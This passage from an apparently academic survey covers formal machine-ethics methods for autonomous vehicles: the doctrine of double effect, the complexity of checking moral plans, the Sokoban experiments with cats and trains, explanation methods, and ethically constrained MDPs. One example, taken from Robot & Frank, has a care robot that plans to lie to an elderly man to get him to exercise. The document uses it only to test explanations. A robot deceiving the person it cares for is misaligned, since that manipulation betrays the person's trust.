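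Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Foot raised it in her 1967 paper with a party of cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, the water is rising behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. They could argue that they intend only to get him out of the opening, not to kill him, even if they have to blow him to pieces to do it. Foot thought that nobody would accept this, because the explosion and the death are too close for anyone to intend one without the other. But she also saw that this reply needs a criterion of closeness, and philosophers still disagree about what it should be.

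The pusher on the footbridge can make the same excuse, because he needs a heavy body on the track but doesn't need the man to die. The footbridge encoding rules this out only because it has the single value "dead on the track". If the modeller splits it into "on the track" and "dead", the death becomes a side effect, and even the repaired test permits it. Similarly, on the slip road, if the car stops because it has hit the man, and "hit" and "dead" are separate facts, deleting the death leaves the car stopped. An engineer who wanted a plan approved could therefore keep splitting facts until it passed, and could defend each split on the grounds that more detailed models are usually better.

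The modeller could give "hit by a car" its own negative value. Being hit would then be a harm that the plan uses, and the program would forbid the plan whatever happened to the man afterwards. This seems right for the slip road and the footbridge, but it is less convincing at the junction, where many people would let the empty car get in the way, especially if the human driver had run a red light. None of the five conditions depends on who created the danger, so a modeller who thinks this matters must build it into the values beforehand.

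### Other formal accounts of a means

Other researchers have defined a means without deleting effects, and their definitions cope differently with the slip road and the junction.

Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia wrote double effect as a logic program in 2015. They used the event calculus, a formal language for describing which events happen when and what they change. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the three deliberately avoided counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) summarises the rules in the trio's later work. These rules forbid an action if it is bad in itself, if its overall effects are bad, or if it causes a bad effect that leads to a good one.

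A program that applies the last of these rules follows a chain of causes forwards. On the slip road, steering leads to the man's death, which stops the car and so saves the two people. It doesn't matter that an event rather than an action kills him, so the program would avoid the gap in the planning definition. It also doesn't need to try combinations of deleted effects. But tracing causes doesn't solve the closeness problem, because if the modeller writes "hit" and "dead" as separate facts, the chain runs from the hit to the stopping car, and the death is a side branch.

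The same group formalised simpler principles that ignore whether harm is used as a means. The principles that Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) list include one that forbids an action if its consequences include the worst of all the possible ones. In the failed-brakes case, this principle would forbid going straight on, because two deaths are worse than one, and allow both swerves. Double effect has the same results there. But on the footbridge, the simpler principle would forbid doing nothing and allow the push, so an engineer who tested the two principles only on the failed-brakes case would not notice the difference.

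Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya also use logic programming, but they do rely on counterfactuals for the condition on means. Their approach is therefore closer to that of Lindner and colleagues, who still object that none of these earlier accounts covers combinations of causes, such as the lamp and the candle.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object to both logic programs for a different reason, arguing that such systems make mistakes when they reason about what an agent knows or intends. Suppose an agent knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the agent doesn't know that Moe is the killer. A system that always lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" will wrongly conclude that the agent knows Moe is the killer. Similarly, if one event both stopped a car and injured its driver, the system would conclude that an agent who intended to stop the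 car also intended to injure the driver. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own logic blocks such replacements with special operators for knowledge, belief and intention.

To check the condition on means, the program removes everyone and everything involved in the harm, instead of deleting facts. If the good result would still come about, the harm is a side effect. Otherwise it is a means. Thomson's test, in which the one person vanishes just before the agent acts, works in much the same way. With the man gone from the slip road, the car rolls on and kills the two people, so the program classifies his death as a means. It no longer matters whether an event killed him or whether "hit" and "dead" are separate facts, because both facts involve the same man.

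They tried this on a trolley heading for two people, with a third person either on a side track or beside the line. Using a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical statements, they found that turning the trolley complied with the doctrine and pushing the third person did not. Nothing in their model labelled the push as forbidden, so it failed only the condition on means. Checking that condition took about half a second for turning the trolley and less than a tenth of a second for the push. They left out the further condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because it requires a kind of reasoning that is very hard to automate.

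At the junction, their definition still depends on the encoding. If the harm is "driver injured", the program removes the driver. Provided the model describes his car's motion without mentioning him, the car keeps rolling and the empty car stops it, so the injury counts as a side effect. If the harm is "driver crashed into the empty car", the program also removes the empty car and the pedestrian dies, so the same injury counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive when the cause and the result involve the same object. For example, when somebody breaks a window with a bat, the program removes the window along with the bat.

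They also sketched a simpler definition for planners, in which a fact counts as a means to a later effect if it is a precondition of some earlier action in the plan. Lindner and colleagues refute this in the workshop version with a robot that announces tea, then serves Bob, then serves Alice. Bob's wanting tea is a precondition of serving him, and Alice gets her tea afterwards, so by this definition Bob's wish is a means to Alice's tea. Yet Alice still gets her tea if the program deletes Bob's wish. The same error could occur in traffic wherever a plan contains two unrelated actions, one after the other.

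Kant's rule against treating people merely as means suggests another way to look at the person. Lindner and Bentzen (2018) offer several readings of the rule in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*. On one reading, an action uses a person as a means if an event that helps bring about the goal affects that person. The action is permissible only if everyone it uses in this way also benefits from one of its goals. At the junction, the collision affects the driver and saves the pedestrian, but no goal of the plan benefits the driver. This reading forbids the plan under both encodings, because it doesn't depend on whether the injury and the collision are the same fact.

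That reading avoids the closeness problem at the junction, but it can count too many actions as wrong. If a modeller describes the tram's turn as one event that saves the five men and endangers the one, that event affects him and brings about the goal, so he counts as used. Pulling the lever would then be as wrong as pushing the man off the bridge, and so would steering to the verge if the modeller described the swerve in the same way.

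## The cost of checking, finding and explaining permissible plans

The do-no-harm test and the means test both require a program to try every combination of the actions in a plan, and each added action doubles the number of combinations. A car in an emergency can't wait long for the result. Lindner and colleagues therefore studied how hard such checks are for any program. For all but the simplest of their principles, almost certainly no method is fast in every case.

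### Four classes of difficulty

Computer scientists judge how hard a question is by how fast the work grows as the input gets bigger, because this doesn't depend on the speed of a particular machine. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. If you score each ingredient separately and take the ones you like, thirty ingredients need thirty judgements. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple can each taste good alone and disgusting together, so finding the best salad means judging every combination. Thirty ingredients allow more than a billion combinations, which would take about 34 years to judge at one per second.

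Four classes of yes-or-no question matter here:

- P contains the questions that a program can answer in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. Most computer scientists call these questions tractable.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, although finding the proof may take very long.
- co-NP is the mirror image of NP, in which every "no" has such a proof.
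- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. A fast method for one NP-complete question would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists, though this has not been proved.

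Lindner and colleagues classified the task of checking a plan that a planner has already produced:

| Test | Class | What the program has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | P | the value of each action in the plan |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | every combination of omitted actions |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | every combination of deleted effects |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | every combination of deleted effects, and four quick conditions |
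| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | everything the agent could have done |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | everything the agent could have done |

The deontological test needs only one pass through the plan, but it allowed all three options in the failed-brakes case. The do-no-harm test is in co-NP because it is easy to prove that a plan fails. The proof consists of one bad fact in the outcome and one reduced plan that avoids it, which anyone can confirm by running the reduced plan. There is no such shortcut for proving that a plan passes, since that requires showing that none of the reduced plans avoids any of the harm.

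### Two of the proofs

Both proofs use a reduction, which shows that a program able to answer the new question could also answer an old one known to be hard.

Checking a plan against the utilitarian test is at least as hard as deciding whether a planning task has any solution, which is PSPACE-complete. Suppose we add two actions to the tea-making task, so that the agent can ring a bell at any time and can drink the tea once there is tea in the cup. A rung bell is worth 1, drunk tea is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. The new goal is only that the bell has rung, and the plan to be checked is to ring it. This plan ends with a total of 1, so it fails the test if the agent could reach 2, which requires making the tea and drinking it. Checking the plan therefore amounts to finding out whether the agent can make tea. That is easy in this example, but the same two actions can be added to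 any planning task, however difficult. The proof for the Asimovian test is similar. If the absence of the original goal counts as a harm, doing nothing fails the test exactly when some plan reaches that goal.

For the do-no-harm test, the old question is 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", and at least one of them must hold. Lindner and colleagues turn such a list into a plan with four groups of actions:

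1. One action for each variable makes it true. Every variable starts out false, so leaving the action out leaves the variable false.
2. One action for each condition ticks it off, provided that at least one of its three alternatives holds.
3. One action reaches the goal. If every condition has been ticked off, it also removes a harm that has been present from the start.
4. The last action brings the harm back.

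(As printed, the formula for the third step brings about the harm instead of removing it, but the argument works only if the step removes it.)

The full plan ends with the harm, like the plan to pull a child out of a canal and push the child back in. To avoid the harm, a reduced plan must leave out the last action and also the right actions from the first group, so that every condition can be met. Choosing which actions to leave out of the first group is the same as choosing which variables are false. The plan therefore fails the do-no-harm test exactly when all the conditions can hold at once, so a fast way to run the test would also solve 3SAT quickly.

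The proof for the means test is similar, but it uses deleted effects instead of omitted actions. The difficulty of checking double effect comes from the means test, because a program can check the other four conditions quickly.

These results concern the worst case. Stenseke concludes from a wider survey of such problems that perfect moral machines are impossible, but he also points out that small problems can be manageable, since a salad bar with five ingredients allows only 32 combinations. Some hard problems become slow to solve only when one part of the input grows. For the do-no-harm test, that part is the length of the plan. Describing a street may take hundreds of variables, but a plan with three actions has only seven reduced versions to check.

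*Quantifying Harm* (2022) proves that a related problem, deciding whether an event harmed someone in a causal model, is DP-complete, which roughly means that it combines an NP question with a co-NP one. The paper suggests, though only as a suspicion, that this won't be a major obstacle in practice, because even large policy decisions probably contain symmetries that make the work easier. The few measurements that exist for plans are less encouraging.

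### Cats, crates and trains

Besides checking plans, a planner has to find one that passes. Benninger tried this in his project at Freiburg by adding a moral penalty to A* search in Fast Downward, a widely used planner. In the full version, the penalty is the largest number of bad facts in the current state that any single reduced plan would avoid.

Benninger tested the method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates around a warehouse until they stand on marked squares. He added cats, which die if the player or a crate moves onto their square, and railway tracks, where a train crashes if a crate is in the way when it passes. He compared ordinary A* with five moral variants. Two calculated the full penalty for every state, in different ways. A third also checked every state but stopped as soon as it found one avoidable harm. A fourth counted bad facts, whoever had caused them.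 The fifth searched without moral guidance and ran the do-no-harm test only on finished plans. Each run had a one-hour limit.

| Problem | Cost of the ordinary plan | Harm it does | Cost of the permissible plan | Moral variants that finished | Fastest of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | train crash | 10 | 5 | 0.002 seconds |
| 2 | 7 | dead cat | 9 | 5 | 0.035 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | dead cat | 22 | 3 | 0.168 seconds |
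| 4 | 5 | dead cat | 22 | 2 | 744 seconds |

Ordinary A* solved each problem in well under a second. Its plan for problem 3 took five moves because it ran over the cat, whereas a route around the cat took 22.

Problem 4 has the same map as problem 3, but a train crashes in the first time step whatever the player does. The best plan is the same, but the two variants that finished took between about 740 and 850 seconds. The program can skip examining reduced plans if a plan's outcome contains nothing bad, but this shortcut doesn't apply in problem 4 because every outcome contains the crashed train. Before the program can approve the 22-move plan, it has to confirm that none of the 2²² = 4,194,304 combinations of its moves would have prevented the crash. The variants that also ran this check on states along the way never finished. Benninger calculates that even with perfect guidance towards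 the goal, such a variant would have to check more than 8 million combinations.

Rejecting a plan takes much less computation. The variant that tested only finished plans rejected thousands of them in problem 4, usually after trying a single reduced plan in which the player does nothing. The cat lives in that reduced plan, so its death was avoidable. In the failed-brakes case, a program would reject both swerves just as quickly. Approving a plan takes longest when it contains harm that the agent couldn't have prevented. This is a problem for driving dilemmas, where every outcome is bad in some way, so the shortcut for harmless outcomes never applies.

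A* normally gets its speed from a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. Benninger compared a common one, FF, with a "blind" heuristic that gives every non-goal state the same estimate. FF brought little benefit and sometimes slowed the search down. It doesn't take morality into account, so it favors running over the cat as a shortcut. When the program rejects a plan because it kills the cat, the estimates for similar plans don't change, and the search soon produces the same plan with one pause added before the cat dies. In problem 4, the variant that tested finished plans judged 5,619 plans with FF and 4,674 with the blind heuristic. Benninger suggests a heuristic that takes harm into account, but he didn't build one.

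He also suggests forbidding temporary harm. Because the do-no-harm test allows harm that a plan later undoes, the search can't discard a state just because it contains avoidable harm. A stricter rule, like Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* constraints, would let the search discard such states immediately.

### How a planner can miss the better alternative

The test can also give the wrong result because of how the actions are written. Fast Downward replaces a general action such as "move right" with a separate action for every pair of squares, such as "move right from square A to square B". This is harmless in ordinary planning, but it interferes with reduced plans. If the program leaves out an early move, the player is on a different square when the next action comes. That action is for the wrong squares, so the program skips it.

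Benninger gives an example with two crates, one of them on the railway track. The plan is to move right twice and push the other crate up onto the goal, after which a train hits the crate on the track. If the player had waited instead of making the first move, the same push would have happened one square further left and cleared the track, so the crash was avoidable. But the program skips both the second move and the push, so the train still crashes in the reduced plan and the original plan wrongly passes.

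The same thing could happen on a road. Suppose a car behind a cyclist changes to the left lane, brakes and hits her as she pulls across. If it had stayed in its lane and braked, it would have stopped in time. The program finds this by leaving out the lane change, provided the action is simply "brake". If the action is "brake in the left lane", the program skips it because the car is still in the right lane without the lane change. The car then rolls on and hits the cyclist anyway, so her injury looks unavoidable.

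Benninger fixed the flaw by rewriting the actions so that their effects depend on where the player is. The planner then found a permissible plan of five moves, but Fast Downward took about 33 seconds to translate the new task, compared with 0.07 seconds for the old one. For the harder problems, translation alone would have taken hours. He therefore ran his experiments on the flawed version, so a plan labelled permissible there had passed a slightly weaker test.

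### Easier versions of the problem

Researchers can also change the question so that an ordinary planner can answer it. The easiest case is the deontological test, which only requires deleting every bad action from the task. For do-no-harm, Krarup and colleagues use a simpler definition of causing harm, under which a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. They add a marker for each bad fact, which switches on when an action produces the fact and off when an action removes it. The goal then requires that no bad fact holds at the end with its marker on. Any plan that reaches this goal is permissible under the simpler definition, and the planner doesn't have to check any reduced plans.

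The simpler definition gives different verdicts in some cases, such as classifying the drone's bombing of the refugee camp as impermissible when the original test permitted it. But it doesn't include exogenous events. In the failed-brakes encoding, the rolling car causes all the deaths, so every option would pass if the markers responded only to the agent's actions. To prevent this, an engineer would have to encode the deaths as direct effects of steering.

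Their utilitarian method takes more computation. It lists the possible end states from best to worst, then runs the planner on each in turn until it finds one that can be reached. With thirty yes-or-no variables, the list has more than a billion entries.

More recent systems also avoid testing combinations of actions. The prototype by Zhong and colleagues does so by turning ethical rules into action costs. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner for uncertain outcomes that first finds the strategies no other strategy beats on every count, then applies its moral test only to those.

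### Where a car could run the test

Suppose a car plans five seconds ahead and sends a command every tenth of a second. The plan has 50 steps, which gives 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, subsets of actions, the same number as in Stenseke's salad bar with 50 ingredients. A computer that could simulate a billion subsets per second would need 13 days to simulate them all, but the car will have a new plan within a fraction of a second. Faster hardware won't solve this, because a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more steps in the same time.

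A plan made of three manoeuvre decisions, such as changing lane, braking and pulling over, has only 8 subsets. The utilitarian test is also manageable at this level, because three options for each decision give 27 sequences to compare. Choosing one of three steering commands at each of 50 steps would give about 7 × 10²³ sequences.

Benninger's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a plan could be. His fastest variant in problem 4 ran the full test on only one finished plan. If nearly all of its 744 seconds went on that test, it simulated about 5,600 reduced plans per second. At that rate, it could check a plan with nine actions in a tenth of a second. Engineers could surely improve on code from a student project, but simulating traffic is much harder than simulating crates.

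So the test belongs in the manoeuvre layer. Leaving out an action also makes more sense there. We can ask what would have happened if the car hadn't changed lane, but it is unclear what it would mean to omit the steering command at 1.7 seconds and keep the ones on either side. The test would still need the trajectory layer to predict the result of each reduced plan, since a lane change doesn't by itself determine whether the car hits anyone.

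However, coarse actions again hide alternatives. If an engineer combines "change lane" and "brake" into one manoeuvre, "evade", the program can compare evading only with doing nothing. It does not test braking in the same lane, which would have spared the cyclist. Using fewer actions in a plan makes the test faster but can make it miss more alternatives.

Engineers could also run the slow tests before the car is on the road, by checking how the software responds to each of a large set of invented emergencies. Fourteen minutes per case is not too long for work done in advance. This would fit Keeling's view that moral principles can help people examine a design without being part of the program that drives.

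### Reasons for a verdict

After a crash, investigators and relatives will want to know why the car did what it did, not just that its plan was permissible. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney extended HERA to give reasons for its verdicts. HERA represents each principle as a logical formula, so they look for the parts of the formula that determine the verdict.

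The explanations use two ideas from logic. A prime implicant of a formula is a set of statements that together guarantee the formula is true, and all of them are needed to do so. It gives a sufficient reason for the verdict. A prime implicate is a statement, often of the form "this or that", that must be true whenever the formula is true and can't be made any shorter. It gives a necessary reason, because the verdict would have been different if the statement had been false.

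In the failed-brakes case, the do-no-harm principle forbids steering to the verge. The sufficient reason is that the death of the person there is bad and steering causes it. Each part of this reason is also a necessary reason, because the verdict would change if the death weren't bad or if steering didn't cause it. Lindner and Möllney favour reasons like these, which are both necessary and part of a sufficient reason, because they tend to be short and to the point.

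Such reasons don't always exist. Suppose that steering to the verge would kill both the person there and the passenger. Either death is enough to forbid the plan, so neither is necessary. The necessary reasons are statements such as "steering causes at least one of the two deaths". If the software mentioned only the death on the verge, the explanation would be true, but the plan would still fail if an engineer fixed only that problem. Krarup and colleagues apply the same method to whole plans. If two actions in a plan are bad, the program can cite either one to explain the verdict, but it has to list both to show what needs to change.

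Finding these reasons also takes a lot of computation. Lindner and Möllney say their program isn't suited to real-time use. For a trolley problem with one person on each track, it took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer to explain a verdict under double effect, because it lists every prime implicant and there can be exponentially many. The delay matters less here than in checking plans, since an investigator can wait. Lindner and Möllney also doubt that a principle always supplies the right kind of reason. Somebody who visits a friend in hospital shouldn't give as their reason that visiting isn't bad. A bereaved family might likewise object if a company's explanation was that turning a steering wheel isn't inherently wrong.

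### "Why not the other plan?"

*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that answers questions about why a planner chose one action rather than another by constructing the alternative plan. In its example, from the film *Robot & Frank*, a robot caring for an elderly man can get him to exercise by begging him or by lying that it will be decommissioned if his health doesn't improve. The robot plans to lie. When a moderator asks why it doesn't beg, the system changes the planning task so that the robot must beg, and runs the planner again. It then judges both plans by a moral principle the moderator chooses. Under the deontological principle, it reports that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the new plan is permissible because begging is not bad.

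In the 2022 version, the planner also tries to find a new plan that satisfies the chosen principle. Suppose a car follows the do-no-harm principle in the failed-brakes case and goes straight on. A relative of one of the two people on the crossing asks why it didn't steer to the verge. The program adds the requirements that the car steer to the verge and that the plan satisfy do-no-harm. No plan meets both, so the program drops the moral requirement and plans again. It then finds the reasons for both verdicts and states the difference. Going straight on was permissible because no action of the car caused the two deaths, while steering to the verge was impermissible because it would have killed the person there.

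The relative can repeat the question under the utilitarian principle and learn that steering to the verge would have been permissible. Krarup and colleagues intend users to keep asking questions until they understand the plan or find one that meets their own standards. This helps someone decide how a robot should behave. After a crash, it would mainly show that the verdict depended on a principle the manufacturer had chosen, and the program cannot justify that choice. The explanation also depends on the encoding, since the car counts as causing neither of the two deaths only because the modeller treated rolling straight on as doing nothing.

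Krarup and colleagues tested whether explanations of this kind help people understand a robot's principles. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Each participant read about the switch version of the trolley problem and saw a robot's verdict with an explanation of one sentence or slightly more, based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Three of the six versions of the explanation also explained the verdict on the alternative. Participants then read about the footbridge version and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts, regardless of their own views.

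People who had read the utilitarian explanation were more likely to expect the robot to approve of pushing the man than those who had read either of the others. Mentioning the alternative seemed to strengthen the explanations' effects, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the comparison for themselves.

The study used only one pair of dilemmas and three principles that each fit into a sentence. It didn't include double effect, whose five conditions would be much harder to convey. The researchers argue that participants can't simply have relied on their own moral views, since the groups gave different answers. This is convincing for the utilitarian groups, who had read that saving five lives is better than saving one and could apply that to the bridge. Participants given the deontological explanation had read only that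 pulling a lever isn't inherently bad. The explanation didn't cover pushing, so anyone who used it to predict that the robot would forbid the push had to judge for themselves that pushing a man off a bridge is inherently bad.

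## Moral constraints when outcomes are uncertain

The tests described so far run a plan once and inspect the result, which works only if each action has a single result. Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian who has one foot off the kerb. She may step back or walk on, and the car can detect which only when it is closer. A fixed sequence of actions commits the car before then. If the plan is "slow down, then drive on", the car hits her if she walks on. If it is "slow down, then stop", the car delays its passenger needlessly if she steps back. The car needs a rule that tells it to slow down, then drive on if she has stepped back and stop if she hasn't.

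A rule of this kind, which gives an action for every state, is a policy. Researchers usually compute policies from a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- S, a set of states;
- A, a set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that step, which can be negative;
- d(s), the probability of starting in state s.

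The value V(s) of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1. The best policy has a value V* that satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V*(s′)]

In each state, the agent picks the action with the best average of immediate reward and later value over everything that might happen next.

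Suppose there is a 70% chance that the pedestrian steps back. The reward is −1 for slowing down, −5 for stopping and −1,000 for hitting her. Without discounting, "slow down, then drive on" has an expected reward of −1 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −301, and "slow down, then stop" has −1 − 5 = −6. The policy does better than both, with −1 − 0.3 × 5 = −2.5, because it stops the car only if she doesn't step back.

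A Markov decision process (MDP) treats the current state as fully observable, so this car can always detect whether the pedestrian has stepped back. The MDP also combines all considerations into one reward. With these reward values, hitting a pedestrian is exactly as bad as stopping 200 times.

### A moral test for policies

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give two reasons for keeping ethics out of the reward. A small change to the reward can change the agent's behaviour in ways its developers don't expect. Combining the task and the ethics in the reward also forces developers to convert things with no common measure, such as minutes and injuries, into the same units.

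Their system therefore has three separate parts. An MDP describes the task, such as driving across town. An ethical context holds the moral information, such as a list of forbidden states. A moral principle ρ takes a whole policy and either accepts or rejects it. The system then solves this problem:

maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

The system looks for the policy that does the task best among those that satisfy the moral principle. Svegliato and colleagues call the value lost by following the principle the "price of morality", and measure it in the state where the loss is greatest. If no policy satisfies the principle, they call the system "unrealizable".

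They offer three principles, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

| Framework | A policy π passes if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every forbidden state f | no action has any chance of leading to a forbidden state |
| Prima facie duties | Σ d(s) × J(s) ≤ τ | the expected total penalty for neglected duties stays within a tolerance τ |
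| Virtue ethics | for every state s, some example trajectory contains s followed by π(s) | the agent only does what a moral exemplar has done in the same state |

J(s) is the penalty the agent can expect to build up from state s onwards. If φ(δ, s′) is the penalty for neglecting duty δ in state s′, then:

J(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × [sum of φ(δ, s′) over the duties neglected in s′ + J(s′)]

A solver can handle all three principles through linear programming, a standard way of finding the best solution under constraints. The unknowns are μ(s, a), the expected number of times the agent performs action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. Each principle becomes a constraint on these unknowns. For divine command theory, the constraint is T(s, a, f) × μ(s, a) = 0. This is slightly weaker than the rule in the table, because it allows the policy to include an action that could lead to a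 forbidden state, provided the car never reaches the state where it would take that action.

The formulas contain less than the theories' names suggest. The first formula does not include a divine command or any other command, and an engineer could call it a safety constraint. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that the frameworks may miss nuances of the theories.

### Tests in a simulated city

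The researchers tested the three frameworks on a car driving between places in an invented city. Its roads had speed limits of 25, 45 or 75 mph. On each road, the car met light pedestrian traffic with a probability of 0.8 and heavy traffic with a probability of 0.2, then chose to drive 10 mph below the limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. The task reward depended only on time.

Under divine command theory, the forbidden states were driving above the limit (hazardous) and, in a stricter version, also driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic (inconsiderate). Under prima facie duties, the car had a duty of careful operation, which it neglected in those same states, and a lesser duty of smooth operation, which it neglected by driving slowly when there were few pedestrians. The virtuous examples showed cautious speeds and, in a stricter version, routes that avoided highways and crowded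 places such as the school. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value that an unconstrained car achieved on each of three journeys:

| Framework | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | hazardous states | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | hazardous and inconsiderate states | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
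| Prima facie duties | tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics | cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics | cautious examples and avoided places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Stricter settings reduce performance more, as expected. However, the stricter divine command car and the cautious virtuous car lose the same amount of performance on all three journeys, because both have to drive at the limit when there are few pedestrians and below it when there are many. The result is the same whether the engineer wrote this requirement as a ban or as a good example.

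The tolerance sets how much the car may neglect its duty. With a tolerance of 9, the car used this leeway to save time, choosing at random whether to exceed the speed limit on the first road of its route.

In a separate user study, seven experts in planning and robotics, none of them experienced in ethics, had to build a moral requirement into the same car. The car could never drive above the speed limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. It could drive above the limit in light traffic, or at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per journey on average. Each expert did the task once by changing the reward and once by filling in the duties framework, in random order. With the framework, every expert produced a policy that met the requirement and was as fast as the requirement allowed. When they changed the reward, most produced policies that either broke the rule too often or were needlessly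 slow. The task took them an average of 45 minutes with the reward and 24 with the framework.

The study tested only seven people, on a task that suited the framework. The requirement "at most once on average" is already a tolerance on an expected total, so the experts could copy it almost directly into the duties formula. The results support the narrower claim that developers make fewer mistakes when they can write a moral requirement down separately, but don't show how developers would handle a requirement that nobody had yet put into numbers.

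### When every policy risks a forbidden state

No one in the simulated city is ever about to die, so to see how the frameworks apply to a driving dilemma, we can add uncertainty to the failed-brakes case and forbid every state in which someone is dead.

| Option | Chance of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | 90% that both people die | 1.8 |
| Steer to the verge | 60% that the person there dies | 0.6 |
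| Steer into the barrier | 80% that the passenger dies | 0.8 |

Every option has some chance of leading to a forbidden state, so the hard constraint of divine command theory rules them all out. It would do so even if the barrier were padded and the passenger's risk were one in a million, because the constraint depends only on whether the probability is zero. The constraint also affects earlier decisions. If the brakes in the model have even a tiny chance of failing on any road, every policy that involves driving could lead to this dilemma, so the only acceptable policy is to stay parked. The virtue framework does no better unless an exemplar has already demonstrated what to do when the brakes fail on this street.

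A tolerance avoids the deadlock, but somebody has to set it. Let each death carry a penalty of 1, and suppose the task reward slightly favours going straight on because it keeps the car on its route, while the two swerves are equally good for the task. If the policy must name one action for each state, the results are:

- below 0.6, no policy passes;
- from 0.6 up to 0.8, only the verge passes;
- from 0.8 up to 1.8, either swerve passes and the car has no reason to prefer the safer one;
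- from 1.8, the car goes straight on.

A tolerance limits the harm but doesn't reward reducing it further, so the planner compares policies within the limit only by how well they perform the task. Linear programming makes this worse, because it also allows policies that choose at random. With a tolerance of 0.9 expected deaths, the best policy goes straight on a quarter of the time, to stay on the route, and steers to the verge otherwise. This uses the whole tolerance, since 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.9.

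With a penalty in the reward, the car always has a policy, and a large penalty would make it choose the verge every time here. But this again requires a numerical trade-off between deaths and minutes, which Svegliato and colleagues wanted to avoid. An engineer could combine the approaches by applying the hard constraint first and minimising expected deaths if it rejects every policy, though the list of forbidden states would then play no part in the dilemma itself.

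Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, regard it as an advantage that a principle can reject every policy, because developers then have to reconsider whether an autonomous system is the right solution. This is sensible during development, but it is too late to reconsider once a car's brakes have failed.

Their paper adds principles that refer explicitly to other people. The developer lists a moral community, everyone whose welfare counts, and describes each member's possible states and how good each state is for that member. This makes it harder to forget somebody, as the engineer forgot the people on the crossing when first encoding the failed-brakes case. Under one principle, a version of the Golden Rule, a policy is unacceptable if any of its actions lowers any member's expected value by more than a tolerance. Under another, act utilitarianism,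 an action is acceptable if the community's total is within a tolerance of the best available.

Nashed and colleagues tested these constraints where two lanes merge into one at roadworks. A car with the right of way can let another car in or carry on, and without a moral constraint it always carries on. Under act utilitarianism, the car always let others in with a tolerance below 1.8, sometimes did so between 1.8 and 3.8, and never did so above that. Under the Golden Rule, tested in a version of the task with an extra risk of accidents, no tolerance led the car to let others in. Below 0.50 no policy satisfied the rule, and from 0.50 upwards the car always carried on, as it would have without the constraint.

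Act utilitarianism always permits at least one policy because it compares each action with the alternatives, and one of them must be the best. The Golden Rule sets a fixed limit on each loss, so it may rule out every option in a dilemma. A car that must act in every situation therefore needs at least one comparative principle to fall back on.

### Choosing by harm once a crash is unavoidable

Chauvier and Dogan, with Nelson de Moura, Raja Chatila and Katherine Evans, built such a fallback into driving software in 2020. An MDP controls the car in normal driving. Its states record the car's position, direction, speed and steering angle, and each of its 15 actions combines a change of speed with a change of steering. The car steers as intended with a probability of 0.8 or 0.9, and otherwise does what a neighbouring action would have done. The reward favours staying on the route and arriving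 soon, and penalises breaking traffic rules or getting too close to others.

If at least one action avoids a collision, the software discards the actions that cause one. If every action causes a collision, it treats the situation as a dilemma and stops using the ordinary reward. It also passes this information back to earlier states, so the car can account for a dilemma a step or two before reaching it.

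In a dilemma, the software estimates the harm h to each road user k:

h(k) = c(k) × (size of the change in k's velocity during the collision)

Here c(k) stands for physical vulnerability. For two vehicles, the velocity after the crash comes from the conservation of momentum, so the lighter vehicle suffers the larger change. A pedestrian takes on the speed of the car, and the car loses none. The software averages the harm over the possible results of each action and applies one of three rules:

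- The Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, starts from the action that spreads expected harm most equally. It then reduces the largest individual harm as far as it can without making anyone else worse off than under that action.
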